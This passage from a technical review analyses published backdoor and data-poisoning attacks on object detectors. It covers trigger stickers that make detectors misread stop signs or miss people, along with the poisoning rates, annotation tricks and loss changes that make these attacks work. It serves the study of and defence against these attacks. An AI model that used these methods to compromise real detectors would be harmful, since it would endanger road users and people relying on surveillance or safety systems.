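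| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | not tested | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The attack worked on more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger, and average accuracy on clean images stayed within 3 percentage points of the detector trained without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues call the averages comparable and conclude that the backdoored detectors would pass validation.

However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with all three triggers, and by more than the averages suggest with the bomb trigger, where it dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. This roughly doubled the error rate. The reported averages probably give more weight to the more common signs. A plain average of the three classes would be 89.7% for the detector without a backdoor and 85.4% for the one with the bomb trigger, a gap of 4.3 points instead of the reported 2.9.

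When the backdoor used random wrong labels and the yellow square, the detector's accuracy on signs with the trigger was 1.3%. A detector trained without the backdoor scored 82.0% on the same images, 8 points below its average on clean images, presumably because the sticker covers part of the sign. The backdoor accounts for nearly all of the further drop to 1.3%. It also lowered average accuracy on clean images to 86.4%.

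Gu's team then put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were nearby and removed the note afterwards.

BadNets does not give a poisoning rate for the detector, but a replication suggests that it may have been high. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated the attack with random labels on 6,889 training images and added an altered copy of each, so half of the final training set was poisoned. Their detector was 85% accurate on clean signs. The trigger removed 99.2% of that accuracy (their definition of ASR here), leaving about 0.7% accuracy on triggered signs. In Gu's simpler experiments with handwritten digits, a poisoning rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work. Neither study shows that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign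 detector by altering 1% of its training images.

### Why clean validation images miss the backdoor

Ordinary validation images, like the test images used to compute a detector's mAP, do not contain the trigger, so they cannot reveal the backdoor. Even if 5 of 1,000 validation signs happened to carry a yellow sticky note, the backdoor could lower accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points at most. Collecting more images of ordinary roads does not solve the problem, because the attacker can choose a trigger that is rare there.

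Checking each class separately might have raised doubts about the detector with the bomb trigger. But a developer who has outsourced the training usually has no cleanly trained version for comparison, and 76.3% on speed-limit signs could mean only that the class is difficult. The low score also wouldn't help the developer identify the trigger.

### Neurons that respond to the sticker

Gu's team also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. The team found no such filters in the traffic-sign detectors, perhaps because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles.

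In the last convolutional layer, however, Gu and colleagues averaged activations over clean images and over triggered ones, and found three groups of neurons that were active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. This suggests that, besides recognising signs, the detector had learned to recognise the sticker with neurons it did not need for clean images. It would also explain why average accuracy on clean images changed so little.

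The backdoor in BadNets is separate from the rest of the network, but other backdoors may not be. Liu and colleagues agree that backdoors use a network's spare capacity, but they designed an attack in which clean and triggered images activate the same neurons.

### From US signs to Swedish signs

For the second route, Gu's team tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. They took the role of a developer who downloads the backdoored US detector and adapts it to Swedish signs, which have five classes. The developer keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the fully connected layers from scratch, using only clean Swedish images. The same procedure with an honest US detector served as a comparison:

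| Starting point | Clean Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The sticker lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for the detector without a backdoor and by 13.3 points for the backdoored one. The backdoor had therefore persisted, but its effect was much weaker than in the US detector, which had misclassified over 90% of stop signs with the trigger. The backdoored detector was 2.2 points more accurate on clean signs, so a developer comparing the two on those signs would have chosen it.

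The neurons that had responded to the sticker on US signs also responded to it on Swedish signs. The errors probably result from how the new layers were trained. Training changes each connection's weight in proportion to the activation of the neuron that feeds it, so connections to the new layers from neurons that stay inactive on clean Swedish signs remain close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, these neurons become active and send essentially arbitrary signals to the layers that choose the class. This would cause errors but would not favour any particular wrong class.

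Gu's team tested the role of these neurons by amplifying them before the transfer. Accuracy on triggered signs fell steeply, which is better evidence that the neurons cause the errors than their activity alone. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, so strengthening the attack this way makes it easier to detect.

The abstract of BadNets mentions a 25% drop in accuracy after retraining. This figure fits the version with neurons amplified 20 times, not the unamplified detector. The amplified version scored 45.1% on triggered signs, 25.1 points below the honest detector, and was also 4.4 points worse on clean signs.

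The test assumed that the developer leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. Gu and colleagues chose this because networks were often reused this way, but Fast R-CNN's training, for example, updates most of these layers. Retraining them on clean images might weaken the backdoor further, but BadNets did not test this.

### Downloads that nobody checked

This attack works only if a developer obtains the backdoored file, so Gu's team examined how people downloaded models. One popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of pre-trained networks whose weights were usually stored on outside servers. Its model pages were supposed to list a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

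In the journal version, Gu and colleagues found no hash on 20 of the 27 model pages they examined. For one popular model, Network in Network, the hash did not match the file, and no one had mentioned this in the 25 comments on its page. They suspected that the uploader had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash. They also found that a bug kept Keras, a widely used software library, from checking hashes. When they replaced a correct hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway, and they reported the bug to the developers.

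Checking hashes would stop an attacker from swapping a file during the download, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the original uploader had planted. The same is true of the digital signatures that Gu's team recommended. A signature shows who published a model, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

### Stickers that fool honestly trained detectors

An attacker who cannot influence a detector's training can still fool it with a sticker, but has to calculate a suitable pattern instead of using an ordinary sticky note, as a backdoor attacker can. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs designed to fool image classifiers failed against Faster R-CNN. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) then used full access to a Faster R-CNN to calculate patterns for printed stop signs.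 In a drive-by video of 405 frames, the detector recognised one of these signs correctly in a single frame and labelled it a person in 190, while it recognised an ordinary stop sign in every frame. The patterns mostly failed on other detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) calculated stickers using YOLO v2 and tried them on Faster R-CNN, which missed the stop sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign must work the whole time the sign is detectable.

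### How far the evidence goes

BadNets showed that a region-based detector can learn a backdoor and keep its average accuracy, but the experiment was small, with one network design, three broad classes and fewer than 9,000 images. Gu and colleagues give a single result for each detector. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the 12-point fall on speed-limit signs came from the backdoor rather than chance.

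The evidence that the backdoor works in the physical world is weaker still. The success rates of 90.3% to 94.2% come from images with digitally added triggers, and only one photograph shows a real sticky note. One photograph is not enough to establish how reliably the backdoor works at different distances, from different angles or in poor light. Real-world tests are very expensive (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*), and researchers did not begin larger physical trials of backdoored detectors until 2022.

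The attack also changed only the class of a sign in the annotations and kept the boxes correct. Detectors can fail in other ways, by missing an object or reporting one that does not exist, and from 2022 researchers designed poisoning attacks that cause these errors.

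## 2022 to 2024: poisoning attacks designed for detectors

From 2022, researchers designed poisoning attacks that went beyond changing class labels as in BadNets. Some added boxes to the annotations where there was no object, and others deleted the boxes of real objects. In most of these attacks, the attacker supplies training data but takes no part in the training.

### Four effects of a trigger

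Chan and colleagues planted backdoors with four different effects, using "person" as the attacker's chosen class in their main tests:

- A false object appears. The detector reports a person where there is only a trigger, for example on an empty road.
- One object changes class. A car with the trigger on it becomes a "person".
- All objects change class. A single trigger in the image turns everything in it into a "person".
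- An object vanishes. The detector misses a person who carries the trigger.

Later work has kept most of this scheme. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) and *ODPure* (2026) both distinguish misclassification, disappearance and generation, and treat class changes as a single type.

Chan's team defined the attack success rate (ASR) differently for each effect. For false objects, it is the share of triggers that produce a "person" box with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. For class changes, it is the number of boxes that turn into "person", divided by the number of objects of other classes. For disappearance, it is the share of people whose box vanishes or falls below a confidence of 0.5.

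They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, on poisoned data with a small chessboard pattern as the trigger:

| Effect | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 10% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| One object changes class | 30% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| All objects change class | 30% | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
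| Object vanishes | 20% | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

The figure for YOLOv3 on VOC is 75.7% for both class changes, but Chan and colleagues write that changing all objects always worked less often than changing one. The second 75.7% is probably a copying error.

False objects were the easiest effect to produce. The detector only has to recognise the trigger, whatever surrounds it, and the false boxes had an average confidence above 0.95, so a stricter confidence threshold would not remove them. To hide a person, the trigger has to cancel the evidence from the person's own features. *TransCAB* (2022) adds that a detector proposes many boxes for each object, and the attack must suppress them all. Even so, hiding sometimes succeeded more often than changing an object's class. On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 80.0% of triggered people but changed the class of only 62.8% of triggered objects.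 Chan's team attributes the lower figure to COCO's many small objects, which the detector often fails to find.

The same triggers hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors trained on clean data, so the disappearances do not come from the trigger covering part of the person. The vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, so they were not borderline cases either.

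This backdoor might not show up in the main accuracy figure, mAP, even on a test set full of triggers. With triggers on the people in the VOC test images, Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" fell from 76.6% to 27.1%, but its mAP fell only from 76.7% to 74.5% because mAP is an average over twenty classes. On COCO, which has eighty classes, mAP fell by 0.8 points.

The poisoning rates are high. At 30%, the attacker would have to alter about 35,000 of COCO's 118,000 training images, which is feasible for someone who publishes an entire dataset but not for someone who contributes a few pictures. Chan and colleagues also found that the ASR depends heavily on the poisoning rate. In a test with sheep instead of people and 1% of the images poisoned, the detector missed 37.2% of triggered sheep, compared with 4.7% for an unpoisoned detector. This test changed both the class and the poisoning rate, so it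 doesn't show how much each contributed to the lower ASR.

### A weaker result in a later test

Wang, Shen and colleagues reimplemented both class-change attacks in *FBAO* with the original settings. On Faster R-CNN and VOC, the one-object attack changed the class of 32.8% of triggered objects, and the all-objects attack changed the class of 15.2%. Chan's team had reported 88.2% and 61.5%, respectively.

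Wang and colleagues count a success only if the new box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object. In the one-object attack, the detector reported the attacker's class for another 45.9% of triggered objects but placed the box badly, so the backdoor changed the class in about 79% of cases. Chan's measure also required an IoU above 0.5, so this requirement does not explain the gap between the studies.

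Wang's team had a reason to want low scores for these attacks, because they were presenting a rival one. Even so, the gap between the two sets of results is large enough to suggest that class-change rates depend strongly on how researchers train the detector. The team's own attack changes an object's class when its part of the image contains noise that people can hardly see. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it worked on 58.6% of triggered objects with Faster R-CNN on VOC and 71.6% on COCO.

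### What retraining on clean images removes

Chan and colleagues also took the role of a developer who downloads a detector trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tunes it on clean VOC images. Some backdoors survived almost intact:

| Effect | Faster R-CNN before | Faster R-CNN after | YOLOv3 before | YOLOv3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| One object changes class | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
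| All objects change class | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Object vanishes | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC, which may account for part of the difference. The pattern is still the same for both detectors.

Chan's explanation is that creating false objects depends only on the trigger, which looks the same in both datasets. Making people disappear also depends on what people look like, which is similar in both. Changing an object's class depends on the features of many classes, some of which differ between the datasets. In VOC, "tv" covers monitors and laptops as well as televisions, whereas COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of "tv" objects.

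The explanation is plausible, but two classes are weak evidence for it. Cars look much the same in both datasets, and most of them kept their class too. Fine-tuning may also weaken class changes simply because it retrains the layers that predict the class.

In Chan's test, the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen class after retraining, whereas in BadNets it had caused errors that favoured no particular class. One likely reason is that both of Chan's datasets contain people, so the retrained detector learns to recognise "person" from features that the trigger also activates.

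### How false annotations reach the RPN and the detection head

None of these results shows which part of Faster R-CNN learned each backdoor. The training rules in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) allow some predictions, but these are inferences rather than published findings.

| False annotation | Labels in the RPN | Labels in the detection head |
|---|---|---|
| Changed class | no change | proposals on the object get the wrong class |
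| Added box | at least one anchor on background becomes positive | proposals on the false box get the attacker's class |
| Deleted box | positive anchors become negative | proposals on the object become background or never enter the sample |

If an attacker relabels a car as a person, the RPN's training examples stay the same because the RPN doesn't use class labels. But the head is trained to classify every proposal that fits the car well enough as a person, and it learns its box corrections for "person" from the car's box.

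An added box affects both stages of Faster R-CNN. The false boxes in Chan's main tests measured 30 by 60 pixels. Faster R-CNN enlarges a typical VOC photograph by a factor of 1.6, which would make such a box 48 by 96 pixels. The closest anchor shape is 91 by 181 pixels, so the highest possible IoU is 4,608 / 16,471 = 0.28. This is far below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a positive anchor, but the anchor that best matches the box still counts as positive.

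The RPN samples 256 anchors per step and favours positives, which gives the false box a large influence. In a photograph with 6 positive anchors and about 6,000 usable anchors in total, the sample contains all 6 positives and 250 negatives. An anchor that the attacker has made positive would therefore be sampled every time, while an ordinary background anchor would be sampled about once in 24 passes.

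A deleted box has the opposite effect. Suppose a person had 20 positive anchors before the attacker deleted the annotation, and no other annotated object is nearby. All 20 are now negative. If the photograph still has 6 positives from other objects, the expected number of the person's anchors in the sample is

20 × 250 / 6,000 = 0.83

In about 43% of passes, the sample would contain no negative examples from the unannotated person. Ren and colleagues trained the RPN for 80,000 steps on about 5,000 VOC photographs, one per step, so it processed each photograph about 16 times. Over those passes, the person would supply about 13 negative examples, compared with 320 positive ones if the person had been annotated.

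These 13 examples may still matter. If the RPN gives an anchor on the person a probability of 0.95 for "object", the loss for the false label is −log 0.05 = 3.0. A background anchor that the RPN correctly gives a probability of 0.95 for "background" has a loss of 0.05, so one anchor on the person adds as much to the total loss as nearly 60 of these.

The head's response depends on the implementation. With Girshick's lower IoU limit of 0.1 for background examples, the head would never learn to treat an isolated, unannotated person as background. It could still learn to treat a person as background from an unannotated cyclist whose bicycle kept its annotation, because the cyclist's box overlaps the bicycle's.

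Without that limit, as in the COCO version of Faster R-CNN and NVIDIA's sample configuration, the head can use any unannotated person as a background example. This is more likely than in the RPN because proposals cluster on likely objects. If 60 of the 2,000 proposals were on the person, a sample with 48 background regions would include 1.4 of them on average.

In Chan's results, disappearance attacks succeeded more often on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3, with rates of 67.3% versus 55.3% on VOC and 80.0% versus 57.4% on COCO. The RPN's sampling alone might suggest the opposite, since the RPN samples few background positions while YOLOv3's loss covers them across the whole image. At a poisoning rate of 20%, rare sampling gave no visible protection. Training the same Faster R-CNN with lower limits of 0 and 0.1 would show how much of the backdoor the head learns.

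Overlapping objects further complicate disappearance attacks. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* points out that a trigger on one object may also lie inside another object's box. The detector then gets conflicting examples, because the same trigger appears in the box of an object whose annotation was removed and in the box of one whose annotation was kept.

### Hiding objects of any class

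In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that hides any object with the trigger on it, whereas Chan's disappearance attack hides a single class. They assume the attacker can change a small part of the training data but knows nothing else about the training. Their poisoning rate was 5%, but their formula seems to count annotated objects instead of images, so the rate may not be directly comparable with Chan's.

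They tested Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD, a one-stage detector, on COCO. The trigger was a white patch that covered 1% of an object's box. They reported mAP, averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, instead of an ASR:

| Detector | Clean images, honest | Clean images, backdoored | Triggered images, honest | Triggered images, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 36.9% | 35.2% | 10.6% |
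| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| TOOD | 41.7% | 41.1% | 39.2% | 13.5% |

The patch alone lowered the accuracy of detectors without the backdoor by 2 to 4 points. The backdoor lowered accuracy on patched images by another 25 to 28 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 1 point. With three other trigger patterns, Faster R-CNN scored between 8.8% and 10.4% on triggered images. Higher poisoning rates made the attack stronger but also lowered accuracy on clean images.

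Faster R-CNN's mAP of 10.6% was about 30% of what the unpoisoned version scored on the same images. The unpoisoned detector was also far from perfect, so the figure does not mean that the attack made 89.4% of the objects disappear. Low-confidence boxes count towards AP too, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from objects that a deployed system would not report.

Sparse R-CNN kept the smallest share of the mAP it reached when trained on unpoisoned data, about 22%. It has no RPN and samples no anchors, so every box it predicts on an object whose annotation was deleted becomes a training example of "no object". This fits the argument that sampling weakens the effect of deleted boxes. But TOOD, a one-stage detector that also has no RPN, kept the largest share, 34%, so differences in sampling cannot fully explain the results.

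Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored Faster R-CNN on a set of clean images equal to 10% of the test images. Its mAP on triggered images stayed below 15%. This agrees with Chan's finding that disappearance largely survives clean retraining, although Luo's team used far fewer clean images.

They argue that people who inspect the data would hardly notice the attack, because annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures. They did not test this on human inspectors. A single missing box does look like an ordinary mistake, but every object with a missing box also has the same patch on it. An inspector who compared these objects might see the pattern.

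### Attacks that leave the annotations correct

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, instead consider missing boxes easy to spot, because an inspector can compare the number of visible objects with the number of annotations. Their attacker alters only the images and leaves every annotation unchanged, so the two numbers still match.

The attack relies on what a detector learns from correct labels. If a trigger appears only on background during training, the detector can learn to treat it as evidence of background. Placing the trigger on a real object then lowers the detector's confidence that an object is there. In Faster R-CNN, the RPN may score that region so low that it never reaches the detection head. If the trigger appears only on objects of one class, the detector can learn to treat it as evidence of that class, and the trigger can later cause a false detection. A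 trigger associated with background can hide objects of any class, whereas Chan's disappearance attack needs one chosen class.

Cheng and colleagues tested four detectors on COCO. Their main result was an attack success rate of more than 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Although the annotations are correct, someone who looks at the photographs could still notice the same pattern in many of them. The attacker can make the trigger partly transparent to reduce this risk.

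Faster R-CNN's loss suggests that a detector learns less from this kind of poisoning than from deleted boxes. A patch of road with a trigger on it is still background, so if the RPN already classifies it that way, the loss is small. A person whose box has been deleted produces a much larger loss. This is again an inference from the training rules, but a 2024 comparison, described at the end of this section, supports it.

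*TransCAB* describes an attack in which the annotations are correct only for the image that a person sees. Training software usually resizes photographs to the detector's input size, and in this attack the picture's content changes when the software shrinks it. An inspector might see a street with a bicycle and one pedestrian, both correctly annotated. The shrunken version also contains a person in a particular T-shirt, who has no box. This has the same effect on training as deleting that person's annotation, with the T-shirt as the trigger. The same method can give the person in the T-shirt a false class, such as "dining table".

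*TransCAB* reports an attack success rate above 90% in real-world scenes for YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet (a one-stage detector) and Faster R-CNN, with as little as 0.14% of the dataset poisoned, a far smaller share than in the other attacks. That would be about 165 images in a dataset the size of COCO. The poisoned images also worked on a detector other than the one they were made for.

The attack works only if the attacker knows the detector's input size and resizing method, although most developers use common defaults. It also requires that the inspector look at the images before they are resized, and that the photographs be larger than the detector's input. A typical VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels would not meet the size condition for the original Faster R-CNN, which enlarges it.

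### Detector Collapse disables the whole detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, designed a backdoor that makes the detector useless for the entire image whenever a trigger appears anywhere in it. They assume a much more powerful attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a dishonest cloud service. The attacker leaves the annotations correct but changes the loss so that the detector learns one behaviour for clean images and another for triggered ones.

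The attack has two versions. Sponge floods the output with false boxes, and Blinding makes the detector treat everything as background. Both act on the object score, which in Faster R-CNN comes from the RPN, and on the class probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the new loss in tests on YOLOv5, a one-stage detector, the part for the object score mattered most.

They compared their backdoor with earlier attacks, using a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. These are the mAP values on VOC, averaged over the ten COCO thresholds:

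| Attack | Attacker controls | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 49.8% | 46.6% |
| False object appears | images and annotations | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| All objects change class | images and annotations | 46.1% | 28.3% |
| Disappearance, correct annotations | images | 47.7% | 40.0% |
| Disappearance, any class | images and annotations | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Blinding | whole training process | 48.2% | 11.1% |
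| Sponge | whole training process | 47.9% | 0.6% |

Faster R-CNN's score on VOC fell from 47.9% to 0.6%, a loss of 98.7%, though Zhang's team claims about 99.9%. On COCO, Sponge lowered mAP from 35.8% to 0.4%. A score this close to zero means nearly all the correct boxes have disappeared or rank below many false ones.

The comparison favours the new attack because each test image had one trigger in a random place, and most of the earlier attacks affect only objects close to the trigger. An attack that hides one pedestrian perfectly would barely change the mAP for a street full of people. The earlier attacks also require less of the attacker, who needs only access to the data.

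The two disappearance attacks from earlier studies are easier to compare with each other because both depend on a nearby trigger. Deleting annotations lowered mAP on triggered images to 17.4%, while leaving them correct lowered it only to 40.0%. The results on COCO were similar, at 16.6% and 29.3%. These results support the inference that the detector learns more from unannotated objects than from triggers on background. Zhang cites the attack with correct annotations inconsistently, but the description matches Cheng's.

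Sponge also slows the detector down, because NMS has to process many more boxes. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Faster R-CNN's time per VOC image rose from 90.5 to 825.2 milliseconds, and YOLOv5's rose from 6.1 to 120.9 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues summarise the delay as a factor of 7 to 10, but that average includes much slower runs on an ordinary processor. On graphics cards, YOLOv5 became about 20 times slower. They also describe the running time of NMS as factorial, which overstates the problem, because NMS compares each pair of boxes at most once. Ten times as many boxes therefore need up to a hundred times as many comparisons.

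Zhang's team also tested physical triggers, but only with YOLOv5. They recorded 100 frames at each of several positions, with the camera 1 to 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. A chessboard pattern activated the backdoor in an average of 51.6% of frames across the angles and 34.7% across the distances, but never at the farthest position. The team then trained a detector on varied pictures of basketballs and used a real basketball as the trigger, which worked in 76.3% of frames across the angles, 75.0% across the distances and 40.5% at the farthest position. Most of the digital tests on Faster R-CNN also used fixed patterns as triggers, so a printed trigger in front of a camera may work much less often than the triggers in those tests did.

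## 2022 to 2026: tests of the attacks under realistic conditions

Most success rates for poisoned detectors were measured on images into which researchers had pasted the trigger, usually in one fixed position. A street camera captures the same trigger at many sizes and angles and in changing light. Several teams have therefore filmed real triggers or repeated earlier attacks under stricter rules. The attacks' success ranged from almost complete to none. For Faster R-CNN, the outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker controls training or only supplies data.

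### A T-shirt that hides people

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, tested a backdoor that makes a detector miss people who wear a blue T-shirt. They bought the shirt, which serves as the trigger, online for about $3.50. They prepared 552 photographs for the poisoned training data and filmed 19 test videos with about 11,800 frames. The videos vary in distance, angle, lighting and movement, and one scene shows a crowded underground cafeteria. They also tested shirts of the same style in other colours, which should not activate the backdoor.

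| Detector | What the attacker controls | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet (one-stage) | data, or data and training | above 98% in nearly all of six general scenarios |
| Faster R-CNN | data only, poisoning rate of 3% | too low for a satisfactory effect |
| Faster R-CNN | data and training | up to 94% |
| CenterNet, adapted from a backdoored pre-trained model | the pre-trained model | 78% |

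In most videos, the attack on one-stage detectors succeeded in all or nearly all frames. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they affect how clearly the camera captures the shirt. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

The videos average about 620 frames each, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent trials. The attack worked in 19 filmed scenes with a few items of clothing, which is still far stronger evidence than the single photograph of a sticky note in BadNets.

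Ma and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's resistance to the way two-stage detectors learn. Their explanation fits the earlier argument that the RPN samples few examples from an object whose annotation is missing. But they tested only one two-stage detector, so the result may not apply to the whole R-CNN family.

When the attacker could also change the loss, the same poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked in complex real-world scenes. Faster R-CNN can therefore learn this behaviour, but ordinary training on so few poisoned images did not reliably produce it. That resistance helps a developer who trains on untrusted photographs, but not one who downloads weights or pays someone else to do the training.

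The result also casts doubt on part of *TransCAB*, which shares several authors with this paper and reported that its attack worked on Faster R-CNN as well as on one-stage detectors. Ma's team now writes that, at small poisoning rates, the attack works only on one-stage detectors. Both claims can be true only if the attack on Faster R-CNN needed a higher rate than the 0.14% in *TransCAB*'s headline result.

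### Road signs filmed from cars and drones

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference ACSAC, tests attacks on several detector designs using videos of traffic signs and vehicles filmed from moving cars and drones. In the demonstrations, a physical trigger makes the detector report eight kinds of sign, including "stop", "give way" and "80 km/h", as a 110 km/h sign. Another makes it report cars as motorcycles.

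Doan and colleagues' main finding was that a backdoor trained with digitally pasted triggers often fails when the detector sees a physical trigger. To fix this, they developed Morph, an attack that adds extra objects with pictures of real triggers to the training images. Morph needs a separate collection of such objects and photographs with enough empty space to hold them.

Researchers released a set of videos and images of physical triggers, which gave others a common test for attacks that had previously worked only on edited images.

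### Two labels on the same sign

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used these physical signs to retest several earlier attacks. They also used COCO and the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, with a small blue square as the trigger. They tested Faster R-CNN, two one-stage detectors (FCOS and YOLOv5), and DINO, a descendant of DETR.

Their main criticism of class-change attacks is that earlier studies counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the attacker's class, even if it also reported the correct one. A detector can report both because NMS does not usually remove a "speed limit" box when there is a "stop" box on the same sign.

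Dunnett and colleagues therefore measured how often the correct class remained. These are the results on physical signs, averaged over three trigger positions:

| Detector | Measure | Chan's attack | Morph | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | false class reported | 94.1% | 75.7% | 89.8% |
| | correct class still reported | 99.0% | 84.0% | 26.8% |
| FCOS | false class reported | 79.8% | 76.7% | 85.2% |
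| | correct class still reported | 81.2% | 82.7% | 44.4% |
| DINO | false class reported | 79.8% | 42.1% | 81.5% |
| | correct class still reported | 22.2% | 34.3% | 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | false class reported | 82.1% | 73.7% | 67.7% |
| | correct class still reported | 21.8% | 30.1% | 30.9% |

Chan's attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 94.1% of signs by the usual measure, which counts any sign given a false class. But the detector also reported the correct class on 99.0% of signs, so at least 93% got both labels. A car's response would then depend on how its software handles contradictory detections. On YOLOv5, the same attack usually replaced the correct class with the false one.

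These figures also complicate Doan's main finding. Chan's attack uses only digitally pasted triggers, yet for all four detectors it produced the false class on physical signs more often than Morph did. Dunnett's team was presenting a rival attack and may not have used the best settings for Morph. Even so, digital triggers can transfer to physical signs when the aim is to add a false class.

### Disappearance measured object by object

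Dunnett's team objects to measuring the success of disappearance attacks by mAP, which can drop when objects vanish but also when the detector produces duplicates, badly placed boxes or wrong classes. They instead placed the trigger on one object at a time and counted how often the detector no longer found that object with the correct class.

Luo and colleagues reported that their attack worked with both digital and physical triggers. Their backdoored Faster R-CNN lost most of its mAP on triggered COCO images and almost none on clean ones. In a later retest, however, only 44.4% of triggered objects disappeared, and the detector's mAP on clean images fell from 37.0% to 20.4%.

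One likely reason is that Luo's attack shrinks annotated boxes to zero width and height instead of deleting them. Dunnett's team found that the resulting detectors often produce duplicate and false boxes near the objects. When the team deleted the annotations instead, mAP on clean images recovered to 36.6%, but the attack hid only 39.7% of objects. Some of these would probably have gone undetected without the backdoor, since the measure counts every missed object.

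Trigger size also matters. Cheng and colleagues used the same trigger size in training and testing for their attack with correct annotations. When trigger size instead varied with object size, the attack hid only 38.2% of objects from Faster R-CNN, far fewer than they had reported. Varying trigger size during training raised this to 61.9%, so part of the weakness comes from a mismatch between trigger sizes in training and in use.

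Earlier studies had also tested only one trigger position at a time, such as the centre or the top left corner of an object. An attacker who sticks something on a moving car or a person's clothes has less control over the position. With YOLOv5 and deleted annotations, triggers in fixed positions hid 65.1% of the Mapillary signs, but triggers in random positions hid 17.3%.

### More poisoned data did not repair the attacks

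Dunnett's team tested whether an attacker could overcome these problems by poisoning more images, using traffic signs and poisoning rates of up to 100%. For the attacks that delete or shrink boxes, higher rates made them only modestly more successful and severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

This result makes sense for deleted annotations, because at a rate of 100%, every object large enough to carry the trigger has the trigger on it and no usable box. The detector then has almost no ordinary examples from which to learn to detect objects without the trigger.

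In Chan's class-change attack, DINO and YOLOv5 could learn to stop reporting the correct class as the poisoning rate rose, but Faster R-CNN and FCOS still reported both the correct class and the attacker's class for some objects, even at a rate of 100%.

BadDet+ avoids these failures by having the attacker control the training and add a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently assigns a triggered object to its correct class. The rest of the loss then pushes the prediction towards the attacker's class, or towards background if the aim is to hide the object. The attack also requires a lot of poisoned data, with half of the images poisoned for most detectors.

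On COCO, BadDet+ hid 98.5% of triggered objects from Faster R-CNN and lowered its clean mAP by only 0.9 points. DINO's clean mAP fell more in the disappearance test, from 50.4% to 44.4%. Under the class-change version of BadDet+, Faster R-CNN still reported the correct class for 3.2% of objects, compared with 44.7% under Chan's attack.

The disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN still worked less often with physical triggers than with pasted ones, even though the attacker had full control of the training. On Mapillary signs with pasted triggers, it succeeded 94.9% of the time when the triggers were in fixed positions and 89.4% when they were in random positions. On physical signs, the success rates were 62.0% and 63.2%.

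Dunnett's team concludes too broadly that poisoned data alone cannot reliably hide objects. In their own tests, deleting annotations hid 97.4% of COCO objects from DINO, 94.4% of Mapillary signs with fixed triggers and 70.3% of physical signs. Chan's simpler class-change attack also beat BadDet+ on YOLOv5. The conclusion fits Faster R-CNN much better, because deleting annotations hid only 0.5% of physical signs from it.

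### Are two-stage detectors harder to poison?

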